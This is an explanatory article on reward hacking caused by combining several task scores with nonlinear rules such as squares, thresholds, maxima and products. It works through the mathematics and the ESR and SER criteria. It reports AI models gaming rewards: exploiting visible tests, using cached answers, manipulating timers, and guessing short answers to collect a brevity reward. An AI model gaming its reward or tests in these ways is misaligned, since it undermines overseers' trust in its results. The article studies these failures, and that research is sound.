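# Reward hacking through nonlinear aggregation of per-task rewards

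## How can combining task rewards make an agent prefer worse results?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system that learns from a score raises that score without improving the outcome its designers had in mind, or while making it worse. The best-known cases come from faulty measurement, such as a test that accepts wrong answers. A less familiar cause is the way scores are combined. An agent that works on several tasks usually trains on one number computed from all its task scores, and some formulas for that number produce a higher value for a lopsided set of results than for a balanced set with a better average. Training can then push the agent towards the worse set even if every individual score is accurate.

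### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, an office that a robot cleans or a file of mathematics problems, and receives numbers called rewards. One run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, possibly at random. Because chance plays a part, the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. A policy that earns 8 in half its episodes and 4 in the other half has an expected return of 6. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

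"Goal" and "prefer" are shorthand here. Training makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely, so an agent "prefers" one result to another if the first earns more reward.

Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the number the agent trains on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the gap with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot can pour it down the drain. The second case is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a good indicator tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

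Reward hacking has occurred in language models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several cases that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reported from research-engineering tasks. The models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their speed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan (2026) rebuilt a set of older safety tests as text games with an observed reward and a hidden one. The models scored high on the observed reward but fell short on the hidden one, and further training on the observed reward widened the gap.

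### One number from several tasks

A task outcome is the score an agent earns on one task, before it is combined with the scores from other tasks. A result set is the list of all the agent's task outcomes. With two tasks, the result set (6, 6) means the agent scored 6 on each, and (10, 1) means it scored 10 on the first and 1 on the second.

A list of task results such as (10, 1) can be better than another on the first task and worse on the second, and a standard training algorithm needs a ranking to determine which of the two to reinforce. An aggregation rule provides one by turning each list into a single number. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as a function that takes several rewards and returns one. It describes the choice of function in current language-model training as an engineering decision, which teams tune for each project on the assumption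 that some setting will work. The paper's rewards score a single answer on several criteria, such as correctness and brevity, while the rewards here come from several tasks, but the construction is the same.

Below is how each of the common rules ranks the two result sets. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published findings.

| Aggregation rule | What it computes | (6, 6) | (10, 1) | Higher score |
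|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Adds the outcomes; the average then divides by the number of tasks | 6 (average) | 5.5 (average) | (6, 6) |
| Sum of transformed outcomes | Applies a function to each outcome, here the square, then adds | 72 | 101 | (10, 1) |
| Threshold bonus | Gives a fixed amount for each outcome that reaches a bar, here 1 point for 8 or more | 0 | 1 | (10, 1) |
| Maximum | Keeps the best outcome and ignores the rest | 6 | 10 | (10, 1) |
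| Minimum | Keeps the worst outcome and ignores the rest | 6 | 1 | (6, 6) |
| Product | Multiplies the outcomes | 36 | 10 | (6, 6) |

The order in the threshold row depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 5 instead of 8, the scores become 2 and 1 and the order flips. The product often appears as a geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n outcomes. Taking the root doesn't change the order when the number of tasks is fixed. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI agents in interactive games, reports its results on one set of ten games this way, after rescaling each game so that the median human scores 100. A zero on any one game would make the overall score zero, regardless of the results on the other nine.

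Amodei and colleagues saw combining several rewards as a possible defence, since an agent may find it harder to game many measures than one. They suggested averaging the rewards, or taking their minimum or quantiles. They were thinking mainly of different measures of the same aim, and they warned that some bad behaviour might raise all the measures together. The trouble in the running example has a different source, since it can arise even when both measures are perfect.

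### (6, 6) against (10, 1)

Suppose an agent has two tasks, each scored from 0 to 10, and a limited amount of effort to divide between them. It can do both fairly well and score (6, 6), or do the first perfectly, neglect the second and score (10, 1). The designer cares about the average, so (6, 6) is the better result, with an average of 6 compared to 5.5.

Suppose the designer now trains the agent on the sum of the squared outcomes. The result (6, 6) scores 36 + 36 = 72 and (10, 1) scores 100 + 1 = 101, so training pushes the agent towards (10, 1). Raising one outcome from 6 to 10 adds 64 to this proxy reward, while lowering the other from 6 to 1 subtracts only 35. Without squaring, the same changes add 4 points and subtract 5, a net loss of 1.

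Such a pair is an inversion: the aggregation rule ranks two result sets, or two policies, one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. Nothing in the example requires a broken sensor, a bug in the scoring code or any deceit by the agent. It does what its reward favours, and both task scores are honest. (Whether every inversion deserves the name of reward hacking depends on a formal definition, which comes later.)

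The square is a convex function, which gets steeper as it rises, so an extra point adds more when the outcome is already high. Going from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the square, while going from 9 to 10 adds 19. If one more hour of work would add a point to either task, an agent gains far more by spending it on its best task than on its worst. A concave function, such as the square root, gets flatter as it rises. Going from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41 to the square root and going from 9 to 10 adds only about 0.16, so the same hour adds more on the weak task. With a linear function, an extra point adds the same amount at any level.

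A convex rule prefers results with a lower average only when they are uneven enough to outweigh the difference in average. For example, (7, 4), (8, 3), (9, 2) and (10, 1) all average 5.5, and their squares sum to 65, 73, 85 and 101. The squares of (6, 6), which averages 6, sum to 72, so the sum of squares correctly ranks (6, 6) above (7, 4) but ranks it below the other three. Concave rules can also prefer a lower average. The sum of square roots is about 4.47 for (5, 5) and 4.16 for (10, 1), although (10, 1) has the better average.

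### Why anyone would choose such a rule

Designers can have sensible reasons for squaring scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into small unfamiliar games and counts how many actions they need. Efficiency on a level is the human action count divided by the system's, and the level score is the square of that ratio. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 1.0, one that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, explains that without the square, a system that needs twice as many actions as a human would still get half the credit, and the score would not distinguish near-human play from mediocre play strongly enough.

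That argument is fair for individual levels, but a problem appears when the level scores are averaged. Suppose two levels have equal weight, such as the last levels of two different games. A system with efficiencies of 0.6 and 0.6 gets an average score of 0.36. A system with efficiencies of 1.0 and 0.1 gets about 0.5, though its average efficiency is lower. These illustrative numbers are those of the running example divided by ten, not results reported by ARC Prize. Official test runs stop at five times the human action count, so the second system would score zero on its weak level, but it would still rank higher.

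ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the human baseline at a ratio of 1.15, so that a lucky shortcut on one level cannot dominate a game's score. The cap does not affect the pair just described, because neither system does better than the human. ARC-AGI-3 is a test, so the inversion would matter for behaviour only if a developer trained an agent on the score or selected agents by it.

Research England distributes research funding to universities in England by a steeper formula. Expert panels grade research from one star to four, and Research England's *how we fund higher education providers* (2023) sets the funding weights at 4 for four-star work, 1 for three-star and 0 for everything below. Research England says it wants its funding to be highly selective. UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* still gave the same weights in August 2026.

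Suppose two departments of equal size work in the same subject. One produces only three-star research, so its average is 3 stars and its quality score is 1. The other produces 40 per cent four-star and 60 per cent two-star research, so its average is only 2.8 stars, but its quality score is 1.6 and it receives 60 per cent more funding for that part of its work. This formula would be a mistake for a funder that wanted the highest average grade, but Research England wants to support excellence, and the formula may suit that aim.

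Sometimes only the best result matters. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on single scientific and engineering problems, aiming to find one record-breaking solution. They point out that training on average reward suits this aim poorly. If the fastest known version of a program runs in 2,000 microseconds, getting it down to 1,900 may take a breakthrough, yet a reward based on speed would barely distinguish the two. They therefore gave exponentially greater weight to high rewards. As this weighting gets stronger, the combined reward approaches the highest individual reward. The rewards being combined come from repeated attempts at one problem, so a hundred failures matter little if the next attempt sets a record. However, *CURIO* (2026), which presents a later method built on the same objective, notes that strong weighting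 can reduce exploration of promising directions that currently score poorly.

### What makes the result worse

The running example assumes that the true reward is the average of the task outcomes, and whether (10, 1) is the worse result depends on that assumption. If the designer will use only the better of two drafts, (10, 1) is the better result, and an agent trained on the average would choose wrongly. If the designer values outcomes in proportion to their squares, the scores of 101 and 72 rank the results correctly, and there is no inversion.

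The average is the true reward only if a point on the first task is worth as much as a point on the second, and the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 9 to 10. Many real scores don't meet these conditions. Translations that score 1 and 3 out of 10 may both be useless, while a publisher may be able to print one that scores 10 but not one that scores 8. On such a scale, some curvature in the rule would correct the scores rather than distort them, so a designer cannot tell from the formula alone whether squaring is a mistake.

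The same dependence appears when the aggregation rule is linear. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with an equally weighted sum of rewards for giving a correct answer, using the requested format and keeping to a length limit. On three test sets, the average of the three measures rose from about 46 to 75 out of 100, while accuracy fell from about 56 to 38. Yuan and colleagues reasonably call this reward hacking, because people ask a mathematics model for correct answers and the other two rewards are there to help. But if the average had been the true reward, the same training run would count as a large improvement. The fault in this experiment lies in weighting the three rewards equally, not in any nonlinearity.

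Li and colleagues work out this dependence exactly in a small model with one reward for correctness and one for an easier quality such as brevity. They prove that, in their idealised version of training, every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for achieving either one drives the agent towards the easier one. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum with more weight on correctness, and let p be the chance that an attempt at correctness succeeds, given that it does not achieve both qualities. The outcome is reward hacking only if p times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity. If p is 0.5, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.45 against 0.1, so the agent has learned the wrong thing. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.3 against 0.4, so the designer should want the short answers.

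## Which functions favour uneven results, and by how much?

Many aggregation rules apply one function f to each task outcome and add up the values, so an agent with outcomes x₁ to xₙ earns f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ). The plain sum uses f(x) = x, and the sum of squares uses f(x) = x². If the designer wants the highest average outcome, the shape of f determines which sets of results the rule ranks in the wrong order, and how far the average can fall while the agent's reward still rises. Much of the theory comes from mathematicians' work on inequalities and economists' work on income distribution. Except for theorems credited to a source, the proofs, bounds and figures below are illustrative calculations, not published findings.

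### Result sets with the same average

A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex function never goes below the graph. The square function equals 1 at an outcome of 1 and 100 at an outcome of 10. At the midpoint, 5.5, the line between those points is at 50.5, while the square is 30.25. So (10, 1) earns an average of 50.5 per task and (5.5, 5.5) earns 30.25, although the average outcome is the same.

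Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of tasks. For a convex f, the value of f at the average outcome is at most the average of the values of f, so even results give the lowest reward for a given average outcome. The inequality reverses for a concave f, and even results then give the highest reward. Both results also hold when tasks are weighted unequally, provided both averages use the same weights.

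Jensen's inequality compares an uneven set of results only with a perfectly even one. Comparing (10, 1) with (8, 3) requires a definition of "more spread out", and the standard one is majorisation. One set majorises another if their totals are equal and, for every k, its k highest results add up to at least as much as the other's k highest. The set (10, 1) majorises (8, 3) because both total 11 and 10 is more than 8.

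A transfer takes some points from a higher outcome and gives them to a lower one, leaving the two closer together. For example, moving 2 points from the first task to the second turns (10, 1) into (8, 3). *Inequalities of Karamata, Schur and Muirhead, and Some Applications* (Kadelburg, Đukić and colleagues, 2005) proves that if one set of outcomes majorises another, a finite number of transfers turns the first into the second.

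The main theorem, usually called Karamata's inequality, is that under a convex f, the majorising set scores at least as high as the other. Kadelburg and colleagues prove it by comparing slopes. Let a and b be the two sets, each sorted from highest to lowest, with a majorising b. For each position, take the slope of f between the outcome in a and the outcome in b. a's score minus b's is the sum of these slopes, each multiplied by a's outcome minus b's. Since f is convex, the slopes never increase from one position to the next. Rearranging gives a sum of products, each of which is the drop from one slope to the next times the lead of a's running total over b's. Neither factor can be negative, so a's score can't be lower than b's.

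For example, if f squares each outcome, outcomes of 10 and 1 score 101, while outcomes of 8 and 3 score 73. The slope of f is 18 between 8 and 10 and 4 between 1 and 3. Multiplying the difference in slope, 14, by the width of each interval, 2, gives the 28-point difference between the scores. If f is not linear on any interval, the scores are equal only when the two sets contain the same outcomes.

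The converse also holds, so if every convex f scores one set at least as high as another, the first must majorise the second. Mirsky, in *Inequalities for certain classes of convex functions*, credits the two-way result to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and to Karamata. When neither set majorises the other, different convex functions can therefore rank the sets differently, even if their averages are equal. Kadelburg and colleagues give the example of (4, 4, 1) and (5, 2, 2). Both total 9, but (5, 2, 2) has the higher top outcome and (4, 4, 1) has the higher sum of its top two. The sum of squares is 33 for both. Summing the outcomes raised to the power 1.5 puts (4, 4, 1) slightly ahead, by 17 to 16.8, and summing their cubes puts (5, 2, 2) ahead, by 141 to 129.

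The pair (10, 1) and (6, 6) has unequal totals, so majorisation doesn't settle the order, and the result depends on how strongly f curves. If f is a power, the rule ranks (6, 6) higher, as the designer wants, until the exponent reaches about 1.25, above which it ranks (10, 1) higher. Kadelburg and colleagues also state a version of the theorem that allows unequal totals when f is increasing and convex. It implies that a set with a lower total can score higher under such a function only if, for some k, the sum of its k highest outcomes is larger. The set (10, 1) meets this condition at k = 1, since its highest outcome is 10 against 6, although its total is 11 against 12.

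### Why only a straight line avoids inversions

A gentler curve makes inversions smaller, but no curve removes them all. Suppose outcomes can take any value in some range and f is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. If f is not a straight line, it produces an inversion somewhere in that range.

The proof begins by finding two outcomes, a and b, with midpoint m, such that f(m) differs from the average of f(a) and f(b). If no such pair existed, the graph of f would meet the straight line between its two ends at the midpoint of the range, then at the midpoint of each half, each quarter, and so on. These meeting points come as close together as one likes, and the graph has no jumps, so it would follow the line everywhere. This contradicts the assumption that f is not a straight line.

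In the first of two cases, f(m) is too low, so the rule scores (a, b) above the even set (m, m), although their averages are equal. If both outcomes in the even set rise by a small enough amount, its average becomes better than that of (a, b), but its score stays lower because f has no jumps. The rule therefore ranks the better set lower, which is an inversion.

If f(m) is too high, the rule scores (m, m) above (a, b). Lowering both outcomes in the even set by a tiny amount leaves it with the higher score but the worse average, so this is also an inversion. Convex functions produce inversions that favour uneven sets, and concave functions produce inversions that favour even ones. A function that is convex in some places and concave in others can produce both.

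The argument uses two tasks, but it extends to any larger number by giving both sets identical outcomes on the remaining tasks. A rising straight line is safe because it turns the total reward into a positive multiple of the total outcome plus a constant. (A falling line would reverse every ranking.)

A slightly curved function does little damage, however. Under f(x) = x + 0.01x², the set (10, 0) scores 11. It beats even sets only up to about (5.23, 5.23), so choosing it over an even set lowers the agent's average by at most about 0.23 points. The proof also doesn't account for what an agent can achieve. If the agent lacks the skill or time to reach one of the two result sets, that inversion may never affect its training.

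### Measuring the loss in points

A difference of 29 between the squared scores of (10, 1) and (6, 6) is hard to interpret because the designer doesn't care about squared points. Economists had a similar problem in measuring how much society loses from unequal incomes. In 1970, Tony Atkinson addressed it with the equally distributed equivalent, the income that would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everyone received it (Creedy 2021, *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*). Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas in 1969 (Aaberge 2017, a collective article on Atkinson's work).

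We can measure how much a rule favours an uneven set of task outcomes by finding the uniform outcome that it scores equally. When f is continuous and increasing, this is the inverse of f applied to the average of the values of f. For (10, 1) under squares, the average of 100 and 1 is 50.5, and the square root of 50.5 is about 7.11. The rule therefore scores (10, 1) about the same as (7.11, 7.11), although the average of (10, 1) is 5.5. Any uniform outcome between 5.5 and 7.11 has a higher average than (10, 1) but a lower score.

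The gap of 1.61 points is also the largest loss of average that can occur when (10, 1) outscores a set with a higher average. By Jensen's inequality, an uneven set with the same score as the even one would have a lower average, so the even set has the highest average of any alternative the agent could have passed over.

Atkinson was interested in rules that penalise inequality. He used a family of concave functions with one adjustable number, the degree of inequality aversion, and measured inequality as the proportion by which the equivalent falls short of the average. For these functions, the equivalent is a power mean, found by raising the incomes to a power, averaging them, and taking the corresponding root. The power is 1 minus the inequality aversion, so squaring corresponds to an inequality aversion of minus 1 and therefore rewards inequality.

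In Atkinson's "leaky bucket" thought experiment, a judge moves money from a person with an income of 2 to a person with an income of 1, and some of it is lost on the way. In Creedy's example, a judge with an inequality aversion of 1 is indifferent to the transfer if 50 cents of each dollar arrive. The sum of squares instead favours moving effort from the weak task to the strong one, even if some of the benefit is lost. With task outcomes of 2 and 1, a small loss on the weak task needs a gain only half as large on the strong task to keep the score unchanged. With outcomes of 10 and 1, a gain one-tenth as large would be enough, if the scale allowed outcomes above 10.

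For result sets that aren't very uneven, a simple approximation gives the gap between the equivalent and the average:

gap ≈ ½ × curvature × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The curvature is f″/f′ at the mean, where f′ is the slope of f and f″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The formula comes from approximating f near the mean by a parabola. Spreading the outcomes changes the average value of f by about half of f″ times the variance, and raising every outcome by a small amount changes it by f′ times that amount. The gap is the increase that makes these two changes equal.

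For squares, the curvature is 1 divided by the mean. The set (7, 5) has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1, so the formula gives a gap of 1/12, or 0.083, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. The formula is less accurate for very uneven sets. For (10, 1), it gives 1.84, while the exact gap is 1.61. A designer can still use it to see that doubling the spread between outcomes roughly quadruples the loss that a mild curve permits.

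### The worst case for powers

If the reward is the sum of the squared results, the uneven set (10, 0) gives a reward of 100, while an even set (m, m) gives 2m². The uneven set therefore beats every even set with m below √50 ≈ 7.07. Its average is 5, so an agent that chooses it can miss out on an average up to 1.41 times as high.

This is the worst ratio possible with two tasks. For n tasks with non-negative outcomes and a power p greater than 1, the better average can be at most n^(1 − 1/p) times the worse one. The proof uses Petrović's inequality, which Kadelburg and colleagues prove. By this inequality, when f is convex, putting a fixed total on one task and leaving the others at zero scores at least as high as dividing it among several tasks. If the total is s, putting it all on one task scores s^p. The equivalent, meaning the equal outcome on every task that would give the same score,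 is s/n^(1/p), and the average is s/n. Dividing the equivalent by the average gives the factor n^(1 − 1/p).

| Power p | 2 tasks | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 4.64 | 21.5 |

Suppose the reward is the sum of the squared scores on 100 tasks. An agent that scores 10 on one task and 0 on the other 99 earns 100, the same as an agent that scores 1 on every task. Their average scores are 0.1 and 1, a factor of 10 apart.

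A tenfold loss may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because it arises only when the agent abandons nearly every task and the average is tiny. When scores from 0 to 10 are squared and summed, the loss in average score is at most 2.5 points, however many tasks there are. This maximum occurs when the agent gets full marks on a quarter of the tasks and zero on the rest. For example, (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) both earn 100, but their averages are 2.5 and 5. If the agent gets full marks on half of its tasks and zero on the others, its average is 5, while scoring 7.07 on every task would earn the same reward, so the possible loss is 2.07 points.

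Concave functions can also lower the average, by favouring even results. Under square roots, (10, 0) scores 3.16, the same as (2.5, 2.5). The rule therefore ranks (3, 3) above (10, 0), although its average is 3 rather than 5. The largest possible loss on a scale from 0 to 10 is again 2.5 points, but the worst ratio between the best average and the chosen one is greater than with squares. It approaches the number of tasks, so with 100 tasks the best average can be nearly 100 times the chosen one. Designers may have good reasons to accept such losses in exchange for even results, but a concave rule does not reliably find the best average.

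### Bonuses, maxima and products

The proof about continuous functions doesn't apply to a threshold bonus, because the bonus jumps at the threshold, but inversions are easy to find. With the earlier bonus of 1 point for each outcome of 8 or more, (8, 0) earns 1 point with an average of 4, while (7, 7) earns 0 with an average of 7. With 100 tasks, an agent that scores 8 once and 0 everywhere else earns more than one that scores 7.9 on every task, even though its average is only 0.08.

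The same rule can also wrongly favour even results. The set (8, 8) earns 2, while (10, 7) earns only 1 although its average is higher. When outcomes are just below the threshold, the agent has a reason to concentrate its effort until one task passes, but then it has no reason to improve that task further. A smooth S-shaped function has both problems in milder form, because it is convex in its lower part and concave in its upper part.

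The equally distributed equivalent can't measure these losses for a threshold bonus. Two equal outcomes earn either 0 or 2 points, so no even set matches the 1 point that (8, 0) earns. If the designer adds the bonus to the plain sum instead of using the bonus alone, (8, 0) beats (7, 7) only if the bonus exceeds 6 points, the difference between the two sums.

The maximum behaves like a sum of scores raised to a very high power. As the power p grows, the equal score on every task that would earn the same reward as a given set of results approaches the highest score in that set, and the worst-case factor approaches n, the number of tasks. Under the maximum, (10, 0) earns more than (9, 9), although its average is 5 instead of 9. Once one task has a high score, improving any other task earns nothing until its score exceeds the highest.

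When all outcomes are positive, a product ranks result sets exactly as a sum of logarithms does. Because the logarithm is concave, the product's errors favour even sets. Products can fail in a different way when outcomes can be negative, because two minus signs cancel. An agent that scores −5 on both tasks gets a product of 25, compared with 16 for scoring 4 on both, so it receives a higher reward for doing worse on each task. Spread doesn't cause this failure, since both sets are perfectly even.

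A single negative outcome can also reverse the incentive. If the first outcome is −1, raising the second from 8 to 9 lowers the product from −8 to −9, so the agent would earn more by doing worse on the second task. Summing squares has a similar fault, since (−5, −5) earns more than (4, 4), 50 against 32. The worst-case formula for powers therefore assumes that no outcome falls below zero.

### Changing the scale

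Adding the same number to every outcome leaves the differences between averages unchanged, but it can change how a nonlinear rule ranks sets of outcomes. Suppose the designer adds c to each outcome in the running example before squaring. The lead of (10, 1) over (6, 6) becomes 29 − 2c, so the two sets tie at c = 14.5, and above that the rule ranks them correctly. With c = 15, for example, the outcomes become (25, 16) and (21, 21), which score 881 and 882.

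The shift weakens the preference for uneven results because the square is relatively straighter far from zero. Its relative curvature is 1 divided by the mean, so raising the mean from 5.5 to 20.5 cuts the curvature by nearly three-quarters. On the original scale, the equivalent of (10, 1) falls from 7.11 to 5.99. That is still above 5.9, so (10, 1) continues to beat (5.9, 5.9). Larger shifts bring the equivalent closer to the average of 5.5, but it always stays above that average.

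If the designer instead subtracts 1 from every outcome, perhaps because 1 is the score for handing in nothing, the sets become (9, 0) and (5, 5) and the uneven set's lead grows from 29 to 31. The choice of zero point therefore affects what the agent learns when outcomes are squared.

With a power function, multiplying every outcome by the same positive number multiplies every score by a common factor, so the order doesn't change. With an exponential function, adding a constant to every outcome leaves the order unchanged, but multiplying the outcomes makes the curve effectively steeper or flatter, which can change the order. A designer who uses exponential weighting therefore can't remove an inversion by moving the zero point, but can often remove one by shrinking the scale.

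### Pass/fail outcomes

If each task has only two possible outcomes, applying an increasing function f to each outcome can't cause an inversion, because f matches a rising straight line at those two points. Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Squaring changes neither number. Another function might turn them into 50 and 3, but each additional pass still adds 47 points, so the rule still ranks result sets by the number of passes.

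One intermediate grade can be enough to remove this protection. If outcomes can be 0, 1 or 2, the sum of squares is 4 for (2, 0, 0) but only 3 for (1, 1, 1), which has the higher average. Research England's weights for its top three grades, 4, 1 and 0, are the squares of 2, 1 and 0.

Coarse scales offer some protection, because the proof for continuous outcomes requires shifting the even set by a tiny amount. With only two tasks and outcomes of 0, 1 and 2, no increasing function produces an inversion. The gentler the curve, the more tasks an inversion needs. If f gives 0, 1 and 2.5 points for the three grades, the smallest inversion takes seven tasks. Three outcomes of 2 and four of 0 earn 7.5, while seven outcomes of 1 earn 7.

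The pass/fail exception also requires that the designer value every pass equally. Otherwise even the plain sum can favour an easy pass, such as brevity, over a more valuable one, such as correctness.

Li and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When they trained the model on correctness alone, at least one of four attempts was correct on 63 per cent of problems, and answers averaged 310 tokens. When they trained it on the equally weighted sum of the two rewards, the rate was 22 per cent and answers averaged 9 tokens, because the model had learned to guess without showing any working.

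Taking the minimum of the two rewards didn't help in this experiment, although it gives no reward for a brief wrong answer. The model again averaged 9 tokens and reached only 22 per cent. About 20 per cent of its individual answers were both brief and correct, compared with 12 per cent for the model trained on correctness alone, so the guessing model earned the higher reward under the minimum. When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness and added credit for brevity only if the answer was correct, 33 per cent of answers met both criteria and the four-attempt rate was 58 per cent. That model would have scored higher under the minimum than the guessing one, but training on the minimum did not produce it.

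## Does it matter whether the function is applied before or after averaging?

The result sets so far have been fixed lists, but a policy that depends on chance produces different lists in different episodes, and each list builds up over many steps. The same nonlinear function can reward opposite behaviour depending on whether the designer applies it to each step's rewards, each episode's totals or the average over many episodes. The figures below are illustrative calculations unless credited to a source.

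### Steps, episodes and long-run averages

Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the lists of rewards at successive steps, with one entry per task. Let u be the aggregation rule and E the average over all the episodes a policy might produce. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe three quantities that training could try to raise. ("Scalarised" means turned into a single number.)

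| Criterion | Formula | What goes into the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) | E[u(R₁) + u(R₂) + …] | Each step's rewards |
| Expected scalarised returns (ESR) | E[u(R₁ + R₂ + …)] | Each episode's totals |
| Scalarised expected returns (SER) | u(E[R₁ + R₂ + …]) | The long-run average totals |

The published formulas also include a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. It equals 1 in the examples below.

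If u is a weighted sum, all three give the same number, because weighting and adding the rewards before averaging gives the same result as doing so after. The order matters for squaring, because averaging first gives a lower number than squaring first whenever the outcomes vary.

The right criterion depends on when the results matter. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power plant. SER fits if regulators limit the plant's emissions over a whole year, because daily swings are then harmless, while ESR fits if they fine the plant for every day above a limit. Mertens and colleagues illustrate RSR with a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of each impact, so the risks from many light bumps don't add up to the risk from one crash. Some language-model training methods apply a function to a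 success rate, which makes them closest to SER.

### A coin flip that beats a better policy

Suppose an agent with two tasks can follow one of three policies. Policy P flips a coin to choose between task rewards of (10, 0) and (0, 10). Policy Q always produces (6, 6), and policy S always produces (10, 0). The aggregation function is the sum of squares.

| Policy | Expected outcome on each task | Average | ESR | SER |
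|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 5) | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Q | (6, 6) | 6 | 72 | 72 |
| S | (10, 0) | 5 | 100 | 100 |

ESR gives P a higher reward than Q, although Q has the higher expected outcome on both tasks. This is worse than the earlier inversion between (10, 1) and (6, 6), where the lopsided result was at least better on one task.

This mistake can't happen under SER if the rule increases with every outcome, because SER depends only on expected outcomes, and Q's are higher. But SER still scores S above Q, 100 to 72, so the ranking is still inverted in favour of neglecting one task.

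For the sum of squares, a policy's ESR score equals its SER score plus the sum of the variances of its task outcomes across episodes, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Both of P's outcomes have a variance of 25, which accounts for the difference between its SER score of 50 and its ESR score of 100. ESR therefore rewards unpredictability as well as unevenness. The gap differs for other convex functions, but by Jensen's inequality it is never negative.

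Hayes and colleagues give a similar example that also uses the sum of squares. One lottery yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other yields (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The expected outcomes are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so the first lottery is better on both objectives, and SER ranks it higher, by 18 to about 12. ESR ranks the second higher, by 19.4 to 19. Hayes and colleagues present this as a reason to choose the criterion carefully, but for a designer who cares about average outcomes, ESR also ranks the lotteries in the wrong order.

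Concave rules reverse the effect of chance. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that can choose (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9), where the rule is the sum of logarithms. ESR favours (4, 4) because its product is 16, compared with 9 for the other two. SER favours flipping a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9), because the average is then (5, 5), which has a product of 25. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated taxi that served two groups of passengers. The policy trained under ESR served both groups within each episode, while the one trained under SER served one group per episode and balanced the two only over many episodes.

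Kim and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot, Ant, with a convex function. The robot earned separate rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions. With an equally weighted sum, it moved diagonally. When they instead summed the exponentials of the two episode totals, it moved in only one direction. They then took the average exponential for each direction and added the logarithms of those averages. The robot went one way in 67 per cent of episodes and the other way in 33 per cent. The convex function therefore led the robot to specialise, although specialisation is an inversion only if the robot covers less ground in total.

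### Dividing an episode into steps

RSR and ESR can disagree even when there is no randomness and only one task. Suppose an agent has two steps and can earn either 5 points and then 0, or 3 points and then 3. Under RSR with squares, each step's reward is squared before adding, so the first option scores 25 + 0 = 25 and the second scores 9 + 9 = 18. Under ESR, the totals of 5 and 6 are squared, giving 25 and 36. RSR therefore favours the first option, even though its total is smaller.

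Under RSR, the result depends on how the designer divides time into steps. An agent that delivers six finished parts in one step earns 36, while one that delivers them singly over six steps earns 6. If the designer recorded rewards only once per episode, both would earn 36. An agent trained under RSR with a convex function can therefore earn more by bunching its work together, without doing more work. This particular problem disappears when all the reward arrives at the end of an episode, because RSR and ESR are then the same, provided u is zero when nothing has been earned.

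### A bonus for finishing everything

Suppose an agent has ten pass/fail tasks and earns 1 point only if it solves all ten. One policy solves all ten with probability 0.3 and otherwise solves none. Another always solves nine. Under ESR, the first policy scores 0.3 and the second scores 0, although the first solves 3 tasks on average and the second solves 9.

Pass/fail outcomes don't prevent the inversion here, because the bonus depends on the whole list, not each outcome separately. Adding the bonus to the number of tasks solved makes the inversion less likely. With a bonus of b points, the gamble earns 3 + 0.3b and the reliable policy earns 9, so the gamble earns more only if b is more than 20.

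The same bonus written as a product, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, behaves very differently under SER. Suppose the reliable policy misses one task at random each time, so that its success rate is 0.9 on every task. The product of its success rates is about 0.35. For the gamble, the product is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 0.000006. With this rule, ESR strongly favours the gamble, while SER strongly favours the reliable policy.

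If the ten tasks are parts of a program that won't run unless every part works, however, the gamble is the better policy.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Many people would expect a sensible rule to score two policies equally if they have the same expected outcome on every task. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar condition to argue that society should add up people's welfare (*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, 1955). According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken it for granted that welfare should be added up.

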